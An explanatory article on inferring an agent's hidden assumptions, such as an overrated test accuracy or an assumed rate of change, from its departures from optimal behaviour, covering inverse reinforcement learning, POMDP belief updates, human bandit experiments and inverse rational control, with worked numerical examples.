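# Inferring an AI system's implicit assumptions from its departures from optimal behaviour

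## What a departure from optimal behaviour can reveal

Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science use a family of methods to infer an agent's implicit assumptions from its behaviour. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a laboratory animal, a robot or a trained neural network. Researchers record what the agent observed and did, compare the record with the best possible behaviour for the task, and look for mistaken assumptions about the environment that would make the agent's errors sensible choices.

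For AI systems, the attraction is mostly practical, because anyone can record a system's choices. Nobody writes a neural network's assumptions into it by hand, and a language model's written reasoning is a poor guide to them. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) points out that such reasoning can diverge from the process that produces the answer.

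### A diagnostician with an unreliable test

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a small example in which a diagnostician must decide whether a patient has a disease that half of all patients have. The diagnostician can order tests, each of which is right 70% of the time, or make a diagnosis, which closes the case. The reward is −1 for each test, +10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one. A reward that comes one step later counts for 5% less.

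The patient's true condition is the hidden state, and the diagnostician sees only test results that depend on it. A problem in which an agent gets only noisy observations of a state that may change over time is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses actions from what it has observed.

An agent in a POMDP could try to remember everything it has seen, but it does not have to. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that a belief state, the list of probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible hidden states, holds all the useful information in the past. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the old belief $b$ becomes

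$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ and $O$ gives the probability of the observation in the new state. If the patient's condition stays the same during testing, this comes down to counting. With $d$ more positive results than negative ones, the odds of disease are $(0.7/0.3)^d$. Call $d$ the lead.

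| Lead | Chance of disease if tests are 70% accurate | Expected reward from diagnosing disease now | Chance if tests are 80% accurate | Expected reward from diagnosing disease now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −13.0 | 50% | −13.0 |
| 1 | 70% | −3.8 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.9 | 94% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.6 | 98% | 9.3 |

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward given the true statistics of the task. In this task, that means testing until one answer leads by three. At a lead of two, a diagnosis is worth 2.9, while another test followed by sensible play is worth 3.2. At a lead of three, a diagnosis is worth 6.6 and continuing to test is worth 5.4.

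All of that arithmetic used the figure of 70%. Kaelbling and colleagues define the planning problem as starting from "a complete and correct model" of the world, and their tiger problem shows how much optimal behaviour depends on that model. An agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. If listening is right 85% of the time, the agent should open a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right 65% of the time, it should wait until the difference is five.

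Suppose the diagnostician believes that the test is 80% accurate. This belief is part of the diagnostician's assumed model, which is an account of how the environment produces observations and rewards, chosen so that the behaviour makes sense if the account is true. The right-hand columns of the table apply under that model, and the best policy is to stop at a lead of two. The diagnostician carries out this policy perfectly and is 94% sure each time, but is wrong in about 16% of cases, compared with about 7% for the optimal policy. The diagnostician's behaviour is therefore optimal under the assumed model but suboptimal under ours. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) build a method on the observation that actions that look poor in the real world may be close to optimal under the agent's internal model of it.

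### Five ways to stop too early

A false assumption is only one explanation for a diagnostician who stops at two. Each of the following produces the same early diagnosis.

- False assumptions about the environment: the diagnostician overrates the test, as above.
- Different rewards: the diagnostician knows that the test is 70% accurate, but treats a wrong diagnosis as costing 27, not 36. Stopping at two is then the best policy.
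- Limited memory or computation: the diagnostician has every fact right but plans no more than two tests ahead. Much of the value of a further test lies in the chance to recover from a contradictory result, and a planner with so short a horizon misses it.
- Habit: the diagnostician learned to stop at two in a clinic with better tests, then moved. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* simulates the general case with an artificial rat in a maze. Reusing stored policies saves computation, but in some circumstances it fails and leaves the rat repeating choices that no longer suit the maze.
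- Random choice: the diagnostician usually picks the better option, but not always. The standard formula is softmax choice, which picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$. Here $Q(a)$ is the expected reward from taking $a$ and acting well afterwards, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the diagnostician stops at a lead of two about 41% of the time, because 2.9 and 3.2 are so close.

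Random choice is the easiest of these to spot because it errs in both directions. When the same softmax diagnostician reaches a lead of three, it orders a needless extra test more than one time in five, which the others never do. Errors that always go in the same direction can provide evidence about an agent's assumptions.

The other four explanations predict the same actions for every patient in this clinic, so even a million more records would not distinguish them. Changing the situation would distinguish them. For example, if all four diagnosticians came to believe that the test is only 70% accurate, the one who overrated it would move to a lead of three, while the others would carry on as before.

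In real agents, these causes can also occur together. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* warns against reading every departure from the optimum as a sign of a wrong strategy, since an agent can follow the right strategy but execute it imprecisely. The paper recommends fitting each candidate strategy both with and without such imprecision. The same warning applies to inferring false assumptions. Some of the shortfall will usually be noise, and a method that doesn't allow for noise will attribute it to a belief the agent doesn't hold.

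### Where ordinary inverse reinforcement learning puts the error

The best-known method for inferring what produced an agent's behaviour leaves out most of that list. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In outline, the researcher takes the workings of the environment as known, computes the policy that each candidate reward function would produce, and keeps the reward functions whose policy matches the recorded actions, of which there are usually several.

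Deriving a policy from a reward requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent with given rewards acts. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common: optimality, Boltzmann rationality (or softmax choice), and causal entropy maximisation, a relative of softmax in which the agent also gains something from keeping its later choices random. In their standard form, all three assume that the agent is right about how the environment works. A temperature parameter can account for random deviations from optimal behaviour, but systematic ones have to be attributed to the reward.

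Jarrett and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated diagnosticians who both tended to commit after two positive tests, when an unbiased one would wait for a third. One overreacted to test results, while the other weighed them correctly but had a lower threshold for committing. Both had the same true rewards, in which the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. Inverse reinforcement learning estimated that ratio at 2.70 for the first and 2.60 for the second, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. Anyone relying on these estimates would think both diagnosticians minded a misdiagnosis less than they did.

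Methods that do not infer rewards can make the same kind of mistake. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) simulated a doctor who wrongly believed that a test missed fewer cases of disease than it did. The doctor declared patients healthy once he was about 90% confident, typically after two negative results. A method that first estimated the true error rates, and then assumed that the doctor shared them, inferred a threshold of about 70% from the same decisions. It mistook the doctor's false belief about the test for a lack of caution.

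Inferences about preferences can go wrong in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's smoking very well and still misidentify what they value. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, whereas one that leaves temptation out infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

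*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recounts Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone does not in general determine both the reward and the behavioural model. Working out both the agent's beliefs and its rewards therefore requires additional information, such as known rewards or observations of the agent in several different tasks.

### Why a perfect score says little

An agent that makes no errors can still have the wrong model. With the diagnostician's rewards, every assumed accuracy from 60% to 74% leads to the same policy of waiting for a lead of three. A diagnostician who assumes any accuracy in that range gets the best possible score, and we cannot tell from the records which assumption is right.

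The diagnosticians' different assumptions affect their behaviour once the task changes. If the penalty for a wrong diagnosis rises from 36 to 60, the diagnostician who assumes 60% waits for a lead of four, while the one who assumes 74% still stops at three, which remains optimal. The first diagnostician already held the false belief in the old clinic, but it did no harm there. A perfect record therefore limits what an agent could be assuming about the environment in which it earned that record, but puts hardly any limit on assumptions that the environment never tested.

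One such assumption is how likely patients' conditions are to change. While conditions stay fixed, a diagnostician who assumes a 1% chance of change between tests will follow the same rule as one who assumes none. If both instead monitor patients who can fall ill or recover between visits, old results go out of date at a rate that depends on the hazard rate, the probability per step that the hidden state changes. The diagnostician can never close a case and must weigh new evidence against old at every visit. After each real change, the diagnosis takes time to catch up, and how long it takes depends on how much change the diagnostician expected.

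*Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* shows that a changing environment can reveal a clear difference between two agents. Food is available at only one of two sites, the active site switches with some probability after each attempt, and even the active site sometimes yields nothing. One reward therefore proves that the current site is active, and ten in a row prove no more than one. An agent that infers the hidden state should tolerate the same number of failures before leaving, whether it has just had one reward or ten. An agent that only adds up rewards and failures will stay much longer after ten. If the active site never changed, both agents would settle there and their behaviour would look identical.

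### Acting as if

None of this establishes that the agent has any beliefs. A diagnostic machine could keep a counter that goes up by one for a positive result and down by one for a negative result, and issue a diagnosis when the counter reaches plus or minus three. Its policy would be optimal, even though it stores neither probabilities nor the accuracy of the test. Kaelbling and colleagues derive such a device, which they call a plan graph, for the tiger problem. It chooses optimal actions by moving between a few nodes, without storing a belief state.

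The behaviour directly supports only the claim that the machine acts as if it believed the test was about 70% accurate. Jarrett and colleagues also use the phrase "as if" for their results, and disclaim any account of what goes on in a clinician's head. A claim about a system's internal representations needs evidence from inside the system. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, for instance, decoded the animals' expectations from their neural activity, simulated an agent that acted on the decoded values, and checked whether the agent's choices reproduced a pattern in the mice's behaviour.

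The distinction can matter in practice. If diagnosticians are given a new test that is 90% accurate and are told so, one who works from beliefs will now wait for a lead of only two. A diagnostician who simply counts results will still wait for three, so an observer who took the as-if description literally will wrongly predict a drop to two.

### What an observer needs

These methods all require the agent's observations, its actions, and a task whose optimal policy can be computed. The observations are easy to overlook. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that the experimenter sees everything the agent sees, and that the agent's uncertainty comes mainly from noise in those shared observations. If the diagnostician has also noticed that the patient's skin is yellow, but the records contain only test results, a well-founded early diagnosis will look like a false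 belief about the test.

Raw error rates are misleading without the optimal policy for comparison. Guiomar and colleagues gave people and language models a game with four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After two to fifteen presses, the player had to identify the 90% button. People succeeded in about 61% of games, while the optimal policy, computed exactly, succeeds in 67.8%. Most of their failures were therefore bad luck that no policy could have avoided, and only the remaining gap of about seven percentage points needed explaining.

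A player in the same experiment who keeps pressing one button may believe that it is the odd one, or may just be repeating the last choice. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers blocked some of the buttons in some rounds. When the favourite button is blocked, a player guided by beliefs should turn to the next most probable one, whereas repetition alone doesn't predict which button the player will choose.

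## How a wrong assumption about change shapes behaviour

To recognise a false assumption in an agent's choices, an observer must know what choices that assumption would lead to. The assumed hazard rate is a convenient example because it determines how much an agent relies on its past observations.

A gambler faces two slot machines, called arms. One arm pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. Between pulls, the arms swap payout rates with probability $h$. The environment is stationary if $h$ is zero. Otherwise it is non-stationary, meaning that its reward or observation probabilities change over time. The gambler has to assume a value of $h$, which may be wrong.

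### Updating a belief that can go out of date

Let $b$ be the gambler's probability that the left arm is the better one. By the next pull, there are two ways for the left arm to be the better one: it was better and stayed that way, or it was worse and the arms swapped. So the gambler first computes

$$b' = (1-h)\,b + h\,(1-b).$$

Bayes' rule then brings in the new outcome. After a win on the left arm,

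$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.8\,b'}{0.8\,b' + 0.2\,(1-b')},$$

and after a loss the 0.8 and the 0.2 trade places. This is the same POMDP update that the diagnostician used, except that the hidden state can now change.

The effect of $h$ is easier to see in log-odds, $L = \log\frac{b}{1-b}$, which are zero when the gambler is undecided and grow with confidence. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, give the update in this form:

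$$L_n = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(o_n \mid \text{left better})}{P(o_n \mid \text{right better})}}_{\text{new evidence}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{(1-h)\,e^{L_{n-1}} + h}{h\,e^{L_{n-1}} + (1-h)}}_{\text{what remains of the old belief}}$$

For the gambler, a win on the left arm adds $\log 4$ and a loss subtracts it. If $h = 0$, the second term is $L_{n-1}$, so evidence adds up indefinitely and old outcomes count as much as new ones. If $h = 1/2$, the second term is zero and only the latest outcome matters.

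For values in between, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, describe two regimes. When the gambler is nearly undecided, the old belief shrinks to about $1-2h$ times its size at each step. When the gambler is confident, the second term levels off at $\log\frac{1-h}{h}$, however large $L_{n-1}$ was. Confidence saturates because even a gambler who was certain a moment ago must allow a chance of $h$ that the arms have swapped since, and so can never go into a pull more than $1-h$ sure. The more often the gambler expects change, the lower this ceiling is. According to *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015), the benefit is that a belief that settles closer to even odds can change sides faster.

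### Five wins, then losses

Suppose two gamblers start undecided and try the left arm, which wins five times and then only loses. One assumes the arms never swap, and the other assumes a hazard rate of 0.1.

| Outcome on the left arm | Belief if $h = 0$ | Belief before the outcome if $h = 0.1$ | Belief after the outcome if $h = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Win 2 | 0.941 | 0.740 | 0.919 |
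| Win 3 | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
| Win 4 | 0.996 | 0.862 | 0.962 |
| Win 5 | 0.999 | 0.869 | 0.964 |
| Loss 1 | 0.996 | 0.871 | 0.628 |
| Loss 2 | 0.985 | 0.602 | 0.275, switches |
| Loss 3 | 0.941 | | |
| Loss 4 | 0.800 | | |
| Loss 5 | 0.500 | | |
| Loss 6 | 0.200, switches | | |

Under $h = 0$, each win multiplies the odds by 4 and each loss divides them by 4. Five wins give odds of 1,024 to 1. Five losses then bring the odds back to even, and a sixth tips them towards the other arm.

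Under $h = 0.1$, the gambler enters the first loss with $b' = 0.9 \times 0.964 + 0.1 \times 0.036 = 0.871$. The loss brings this down to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.871}{0.2 \times 0.871 + 0.8 \times 0.129} = 0.628,$$

so the left arm still looks better. Allowing for another possible swap gives $b' = 0.602$, and the second loss leaves 0.275. The gambler moves to the right arm.

After fifty wins instead of five, the gambler who assumes $h = 0$ would need 51 losses to switch, while the one who assumes $h = 0.1$ would still need two. The number of losses an agent tolerates after a long winning run is therefore evidence about the hazard rate it assumes, but the evidence is coarse. Any assumed rate between about 0.04 and 0.16 leads to a switch after the second loss, a rate of 0.01 after the third, and a rate of 0.001 after the fifth.

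### What each assumption costs

Neither gambler gains anything by exploring, because a loss on one arm is exactly as informative as a win on the other. Each simply pulls the arm that looks better. In the long run, they win this many pulls out of every 100:

| | Arms never swap | Arms swap with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler assumes $h = 0$ | 80 | 50 |
| Gambler assumes $h = 0.1$ | 75 | 66 |

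In the stable world, the gambler who correctly assumes no change pulls the wrong arm fewer than two times on average, however long the game lasts. The gambler who expects swaps never settles on one arm, because an ordinary run of bad luck on the good arm looks like a swap, and about 9% of this gambler's pulls go to the wrong arm.

A false belief in stability does far more harm in the changing world. The gambler who holds it adds up evidence from many past periods, with the left arm better in some and the right arm better in others. The total wanders further from zero over time, until recent outcomes hardly affect which arm it favours. If it favours the left arm by 60 wins, the gambler needs about 100 pulls to abandon that arm after a swap, and by then the arms have usually swapped several more times. Eventually this gambler does no better than someone who chooses arms by tossing a coin.

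An agent that expects too much change leaves good options after a little bad luck, while one that expects too little stays with bad options. For intermediate cases, *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) compared observers who each assumed a fixed rate of change, in a world where the true rate was 0.05. After 300 observations, accuracy was highest for the observer who assumed the true rate, and it fell as the assumed rate moved above or below it.

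People face the same trade-off. Glaze and colleagues had 48 people watch stars appear on a screen and judge which of two triangles each star came from. How often the source switched varied between blocks of trials. When the evidence was weak, in blocks with frequent switches, people were right 74% of the time just after a switch and 57% otherwise. In blocks with rare switches, they were right 50% of the time just after a switch and 81% otherwise.

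The researchers then looked for the hazard rate that best explained each person's choices. People adapted to the blocks, but not enough. When the true rate rose by 0.1, the rate they acted on typically rose by about 0.04, so they overestimated low rates and underestimated high ones. The same happened in a second task, where 13 people judged the direction of moving dots. When the direction reversed 0.1 times a second, they acted as if it reversed about 0.37 times a second, and when it reversed twice a second, they acted as if it reversed 1.13 times. Restricting the analysis to later trials made little difference, so a lack of practice is unlikely to explain the errors.

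### The Dynamic and Fixed Belief Models

In many experiments, people seem to expect change even though nothing changes. Yu and Cohen introduced two models to study this in *Sequential effects*. They wanted to explain why people in reaction-time experiments respond faster when a stimulus continues a recent pattern, such as a fourth A after three As, even though the order is random.

In both models the observer is a Bayesian who tries to learn an unknown probability $\theta$, such as the chance that the next stimulus will repeat the last one or that an arm will pay out. Under the Fixed Belief Model, the observer assumes that $\theta$ never changes. Under the Dynamic Belief Model, the observer assumes that $\theta$ stays the same from one trial to the next with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise jumps to a new value from a prior distribution $p_0$, which describes the values the observer expects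 before seeing any data. The prediction for trial $t$ is then

$$p(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{past}) = \gamma\, p(\theta_{t-1} = \theta \mid \text{past}) + (1-\gamma)\, p_0(\theta).$$

The assumed hazard rate is $1-\gamma$, and setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the Fixed Belief Model. The equation resembles the gambler's first step, except that a change leads to a fresh draw from the prior rather than a swap.

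Under the Fixed Belief Model, the agent uses its prior once, at the start, and the data soon outweigh it. Under the Dynamic Belief Model, the agent mixes a little of the prior back into its beliefs on every trial. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* points out that this affects even the options the agent doesn't choose. Suppose an agent rates an arm at 0.80, its prior mean is 0.33 and $\gamma$ is 0.75. After four trials without a pull, its estimate has dropped to 0.48, although it has learned nothing new about the arm. Under the Fixed Belief Model, the estimate would still be 0.80.

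Yu and Cohen compared the models by their predictions over time. An observer who believes the probability is fixed becomes harder to sway as data accumulate, so chance patterns should affect reaction times much less in the second half of a session than in the first. If the observer believes the probability can change, the effect should stay equally strong throughout. In data from an earlier experiment with 1,560 trials per person, the effect was equally strong in both halves. The best match was a $\gamma$ of 0.77, which corresponds to a belief that the probability changes about once every four trials, although it never changed in the experiment.

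### A bandit task in which nothing changed

Reaction times show only what people expect. Guo and Yu (2018), in *Why so gloomy?*, studied choices, using a multi-armed bandit, a task in which a player repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown payout rates. They had 107 students at the University of California San Diego play 200 games each. Each game was an ice-fishing trip with four holes and 15 attempts, and each hole's chance of producing a fish stayed the same throughout.

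The students fished on four lakes, for 50 games each. The average hole produced a fish 67% of the time on the two rich lakes and 33% of the time on the two poor ones. Within each pair, the holes' success rates varied widely on one lake (a standard deviation of 0.18) and little on the other (0.07). The students knew this in advance because the researchers described each lake to them and showed them the catch from ten attempts at each of 20 random spots.

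At the end of each game, 32 of the students estimated the chances of success at the holes they had never tried. Their estimates were significantly below the true average on all four lakes except the poor one with similar holes. The average estimates did not differ significantly between lakes, even between rich and poor ones. The students still caught only slightly fewer fish than the optimal policy would have.

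Guo and Yu compared three accounts of how the students learned: the Dynamic Belief Model, the Fixed Belief Model, and a simple reinforcement learning rule that moves the estimate for the chosen arm a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. All three used a version of softmax choice, in which the probability of picking an arm is proportional to its estimated payout rate raised to some power. They measured fit by likelihood, the probability a model assigned to the observed actions, averaged per choice. Random guessing would score 0.25.

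The Dynamic Belief Model scored 0.418, the reinforcement learning rule 0.404 and the Fixed Belief Model 0.386. These small differences compound over a game of 15 choices, so the Dynamic Belief Model makes a typical student's choices about 3.4 times as probable as the Fixed Belief Model does, and about 1.7 times as probable as the reinforcement learning rule does. It also scored highest on choices not used to fit the models, so its extra parameter doesn't explain the advantage.

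According to the fitted values of $\gamma$, the students behaved as if payout rates changed about once every three attempts on the rich lakes and once every four on the poor ones. This was clearest when a hole failed after producing three fish in a row. Someone who believes that rates are fixed would give that failure little weight, whereas someone who believes that they change might take it as a sign that the good spell is over. The students switched holes more often than the Fixed Belief Model or the reinforcement learning rule predicted, and the Dynamic Belief Model predicted their switching rate most closely.

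The choice of model also affects what a researcher would conclude about the students. Guo and Yu estimated each model's prior mean, the payout rate a player expects from an untried hole, from the choices alone. With the Dynamic Belief Model, the estimates were low and did not differ significantly between lakes, which matches what the students reported. With the Fixed Belief Model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true averages across the four lakes. A researcher who assumed that the students believed in fixed rates would therefore have concluded that they had learned how rich each lake was, although their own reports suggest that they hadn't.

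### Pessimism as compensation

People did nearly as well as the optimal policy despite holding two false beliefs, one about change and one about the number of fish. Guo and Yu suggest that the false belief about the number of fish partly makes up for the one about change. They simulated players with different prior means on the lakes where holes varied widely, and counted the fish caught. The optimal policy did best with the true mean. Players who correctly believed in fixed rates but used softmax choice did best with a prior mean well below the true one. Players who used softmax choice and also believed in change did best with an even lower prior mean. With that prior mean, they caught almost as many fish as the players who believed in fixed rates.

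If a player believes that payout rates may have changed, their estimate for each hole they have neglected drifts back towards the prior mean. If that mean is high, the other holes look tempting after each failure, and a player using softmax choice will often abandon a good hole to try them. A low prior mean makes them less tempting. Guo and Yu (2019) tested this in *Human learning and decision-making in the bandit task*. With the true prior mean, simulated players left a winning hole after a single failure much more often than the optimal policy would. For players who believed in change, the prior mean that caught the most fish also made this rate almost exactly match that of the optimal policy.

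The simulations show that pessimism would help such players, but not that people are pessimistic for that reason. Expectations adapted purely to bring in the most fish would have been even more pessimistic than the students' were. Guo and Yu suggest that the students' expectations were a compromise between earning well and representing the lakes accurately.

The students' reports cover only the holes they never tried, which they may have avoided because they already thought poorly of them. Guo and Yu reply that this would not explain why the underestimates were larger on the rich lakes. That reply is weaker than it seems, because anyone who gave roughly the same answer for every lake would underestimate the richest ones most. The students' choices are better evidence, because they indicated low expectations without relying on the reports.

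An agent can score well while holding two false beliefs whose effects cancel out, so a good score isn't enough to infer that its assumptions are correct. If the agent corrected only one of these beliefs, for instance by learning that rates are fixed while remaining just as pessimistic, it could do worse.

### Why expect change where there is none?

One possible explanation is that people mistake noise for change. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* varied the two independently. When outcomes became noisier, people should have reacted less to each one, but they reacted more. In the study's model, this happens because people estimate the noise crudely. If they think outcomes are more reliable than they are, they mistake bad luck for a real change.

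In *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning*, Ryali, Reddy and Yu (2018) suggest that people may not need to carry out the Dynamic Belief Model's demanding calculations. A simple filter comes close to the full Bayesian predictions by keeping one running estimate, in which older outcomes count for less, and adding a constant pull towards the prior mean. It does not track how uncertain the estimate is. Ryali and colleagues argue that when each observation carries little information, as a single win or loss does, detecting individual changes is difficult and unnecessary for good predictions.

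In a visual search task, the filter matched human behaviour about as well as the full model, which makes it hard to tell what people are doing. A conference reviewer of *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* objected that no evidence in the paper clearly distinguished the two, and said the authors had conceded this. A person who uses the filter behaves as if they believed in sudden changes, but needn't have any belief about change.

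*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2024), a later reply, rejects the false belief altogether. It proposes that people understand the environment well enough, but that keeping beliefs precise takes mental effort, so old observations fade. In the experiment, people predicted which of two rods lightning would strike next. The probability stayed fixed within each block, and people watched 200 strikes before making 200 predictions. Their predictions still leaned towards the rod that had just been struck, and away from some of the rods struck earlier. The study modelled two kinds of mental effort. Only the effort of keeping beliefs precise reproduced the leaning away, and only if people were also tracking how each strike depended on the one before. In both this account and the Dynamic Belief Model, people give recent outcomes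 too much weight in a stable environment, but only the Dynamic Belief Model attributes this to a false assumption.

Experimenters can get around part of this dispute by inducing the false belief. In *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior*, some participants were led to expect change in a stable task. They switched options more often and chose less accurately than participants who rightly expected stability, so a false belief in change can produce the behaviour in question. The researchers expected this difference to appear in their model's learning rate, which is how far an estimate moves after each outcome, but it appeared as more random choice. An observer who had only the fitted parameters would have mistaken the effect of the false belief for noise.

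## Fitting an assumed world model to an agent's actions

Inverse rational control reverses the calculation that predicts a gambler's actions from the hazard rate the gambler assumes. A researcher starts with a record of actions and looks for the assumed model and subjective rewards under which those actions come closest to being optimal. As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher tries out candidates and keeps the ones that predict the record best, but the candidates include assumptions about the environment as well as rewards.

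### From candidate assumptions to a likelihood

1. Choose a family of POMDPs. The researcher writes down the structure of the task and leaves some of its numbers blank, such as the hazard rate, the accuracy of a test or the cost of an action. A list of values for the blanks, $\theta$, is one candidate for what the agent assumes and wants.
2. Solve the POMDP for that candidate. The solution is a function $Q_\theta(b,a)$, the reward an agent in belief state $b$ should expect from action $a$ if $\theta$ is true.
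3. Run the record through the candidate model. Bayes' rule turns the recorded actions and observations into the belief state $b_t$ that an agent assuming $\theta$ would have held at each step.
4. Score the recorded actions. Softmax choice gives each one a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of $\theta$.
5. Change $\theta$ in a direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 2 until no change helps.

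In symbols, with $T$ recorded steps, the researcher looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{e^{Q_\theta(b_t,\,a_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{Q_\theta(b_t,\,a)/\tau}}, \qquad b_t = \text{Bayes}_\theta(b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

In the simplest case, the experimenter sees every action $a_t$ and every observation $o_t$, but not the belief states $b_t$, the parameters $\theta$ or the temperature $\tau$. The beliefs add no free parameters to the fit, because $\theta$ and the recorded actions and observations determine them.

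The parameters enter the formula through both what the agent believes after a given history and what each action is worth at a given belief. For example, a diagnostician who overestimates a test's accuracy will be too confident after two positive results and will misjudge the value of ordering a third.

Modelling the agent's choices with a softmax allows for occasional mistakes. A strictly optimal agent never takes the second-best action, so without some randomness a single mistake would give the correct $\theta$ a likelihood of zero. The softmax also makes the likelihood a smooth function of $\theta$, so gradient ascent can be used to increase it.

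Economists use almost the same procedure to infer what people want from their choices over time, but interpret the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in economic models the agent always picks the best action but knows things that the researcher doesn't, so its choices only look random to the researcher. Both interpretations can lead to the same softmax formula, so we cannot tell from a fitted temperature whether the agent was careless or better informed than the observer.

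### Eight choices by a gambler

The two-armed bandit example is simple enough to fit by hand. Suppose that after the earlier run of five wins and then two losses on the left arm, the gambler pulls the right arm on the eighth turn. We can compare how likely this record is if the gambler assumes that the arms never swap with how likely it is if the gambler assumes a hazard rate of 0.1.

Since this gambler gains nothing by exploring, the two actions differ in value only because their chances of winning now differ. If $b'$ is the gambler's probability that the left arm is better, the difference is $(0.8-0.2)(2b'-1) = 0.6(2b'-1)$. At a temperature of 0.1, the gambler pulls the left arm with probability $1/(1+e^{-6(2b'-1)})$.

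| Pull | $b'$ if $h=0$ | Probability of the recorded choice | $b'$ if $h=0.1$ | Probability of the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2, left | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.740 | 0.947 |
| 3, left | 0.941 | 0.995 | 0.835 | 0.982 |
| 4, left | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.862 | 0.987 |
| 5, left | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.869 | 0.988 |
| 6, left | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.871 | 0.988 |
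| 7, left, after one loss | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.602 | 0.774 |
| 8, right, after two losses | 0.985 | 0.003 | 0.320 | 0.897 |
| Likelihood (product) | | 0.0014 | | 0.31 |

The assumption of no change fits the first seven pulls slightly better than a hazard rate of 0.1 does, but it fits the eighth far worse. Overall, the record is about 220 times as probable under the hazard rate of 0.1.

The same calculation for other hazard rates gives likelihoods of 0.016 for a rate of 0.01, 0.30 for 0.05, 0.34 for 0.07 and 0.13 for 0.2. The best estimate is about 0.07, but eight choices are too few to distinguish it clearly from 0.05 or 0.1. More data would help, because likelihoods multiply across records. If 0.07 and 0.05 were equally probable beforehand, ten records like this one would make 0.07 about three times as probable as 0.05.

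We also have to fit the temperature, and raising it can partly compensate for a wrong assumption. If we keep the assumption that the gambler expects no change but raise the temperature to 0.33, the likelihood rises from 0.0014 to 0.025, because a noisier gambler could more easily have switched by accident. An agent fitted with the wrong assumption therefore tends to look more random than it is.

### Two boxes of food

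A researcher who fits a model to the behaviour of an animal or a trained neural network cannot check the inferred assumptions against the true ones. In *Inverse POMDP*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) therefore tested the method on a simulated agent whose parameters they had chosen. This kind of test is called parameter recovery.

The agent forages at two boxes, with a resting place between them. At each step, food appears in an empty box with probability $p = 0.1$, and food already in a box vanishes with probability $q = 0.01$. The agent can't see inside. It can wait, move, or press a button that opens the box it is standing at. Food is worth 1, a press costs 0.3, a move costs 0.2, and each step spent at the resting place earns 0.05. While the agent leaves a box alone, its belief $b$ that the box contains food follows

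$$b_{t+1} = p + (1 - p - q)\,b_t.$$

Pressing the button sets the belief to zero, since the agent has either taken the food or found none. The belief then rises towards $p/(p+q)$, which is 0.91. The agent has to decide when the belief is high enough to justify another press.

To solve the problem on a computer, Wu and colleagues sorted beliefs into a limited number of levels, because an animal probably cannot tell 70% confidence from 80%. They also let the belief drift at random between neighbouring levels. With that drift, the recorded observations no longer determine the agent's belief exactly, even for a known $\theta$. They therefore used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between calculating how probable each sequence of beliefs is under the current parameters and adjusting the parameters to fit the actions, averaging over those sequences. The likelihood never falls between rounds,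 but the procedure can get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the highest.

Wu and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps from an agent with a softmax temperature of 0.2 and obtained these estimates:

| Parameter | Agent's value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that food appears, box 1 | 0.1 | 0.1225 |
| Probability that food appears, box 2 | 0.1 | 0.1256 |
| Probability that food vanishes, box 1 | 0.01 | 0.0077 |
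| Probability that food vanishes, box 2 | 0.01 | 0.0124 |
| Reward for resting | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Cost of moving | 0.2 | 0.208 |
| Cost of pressing the button | 0.3 | 0.4424 |

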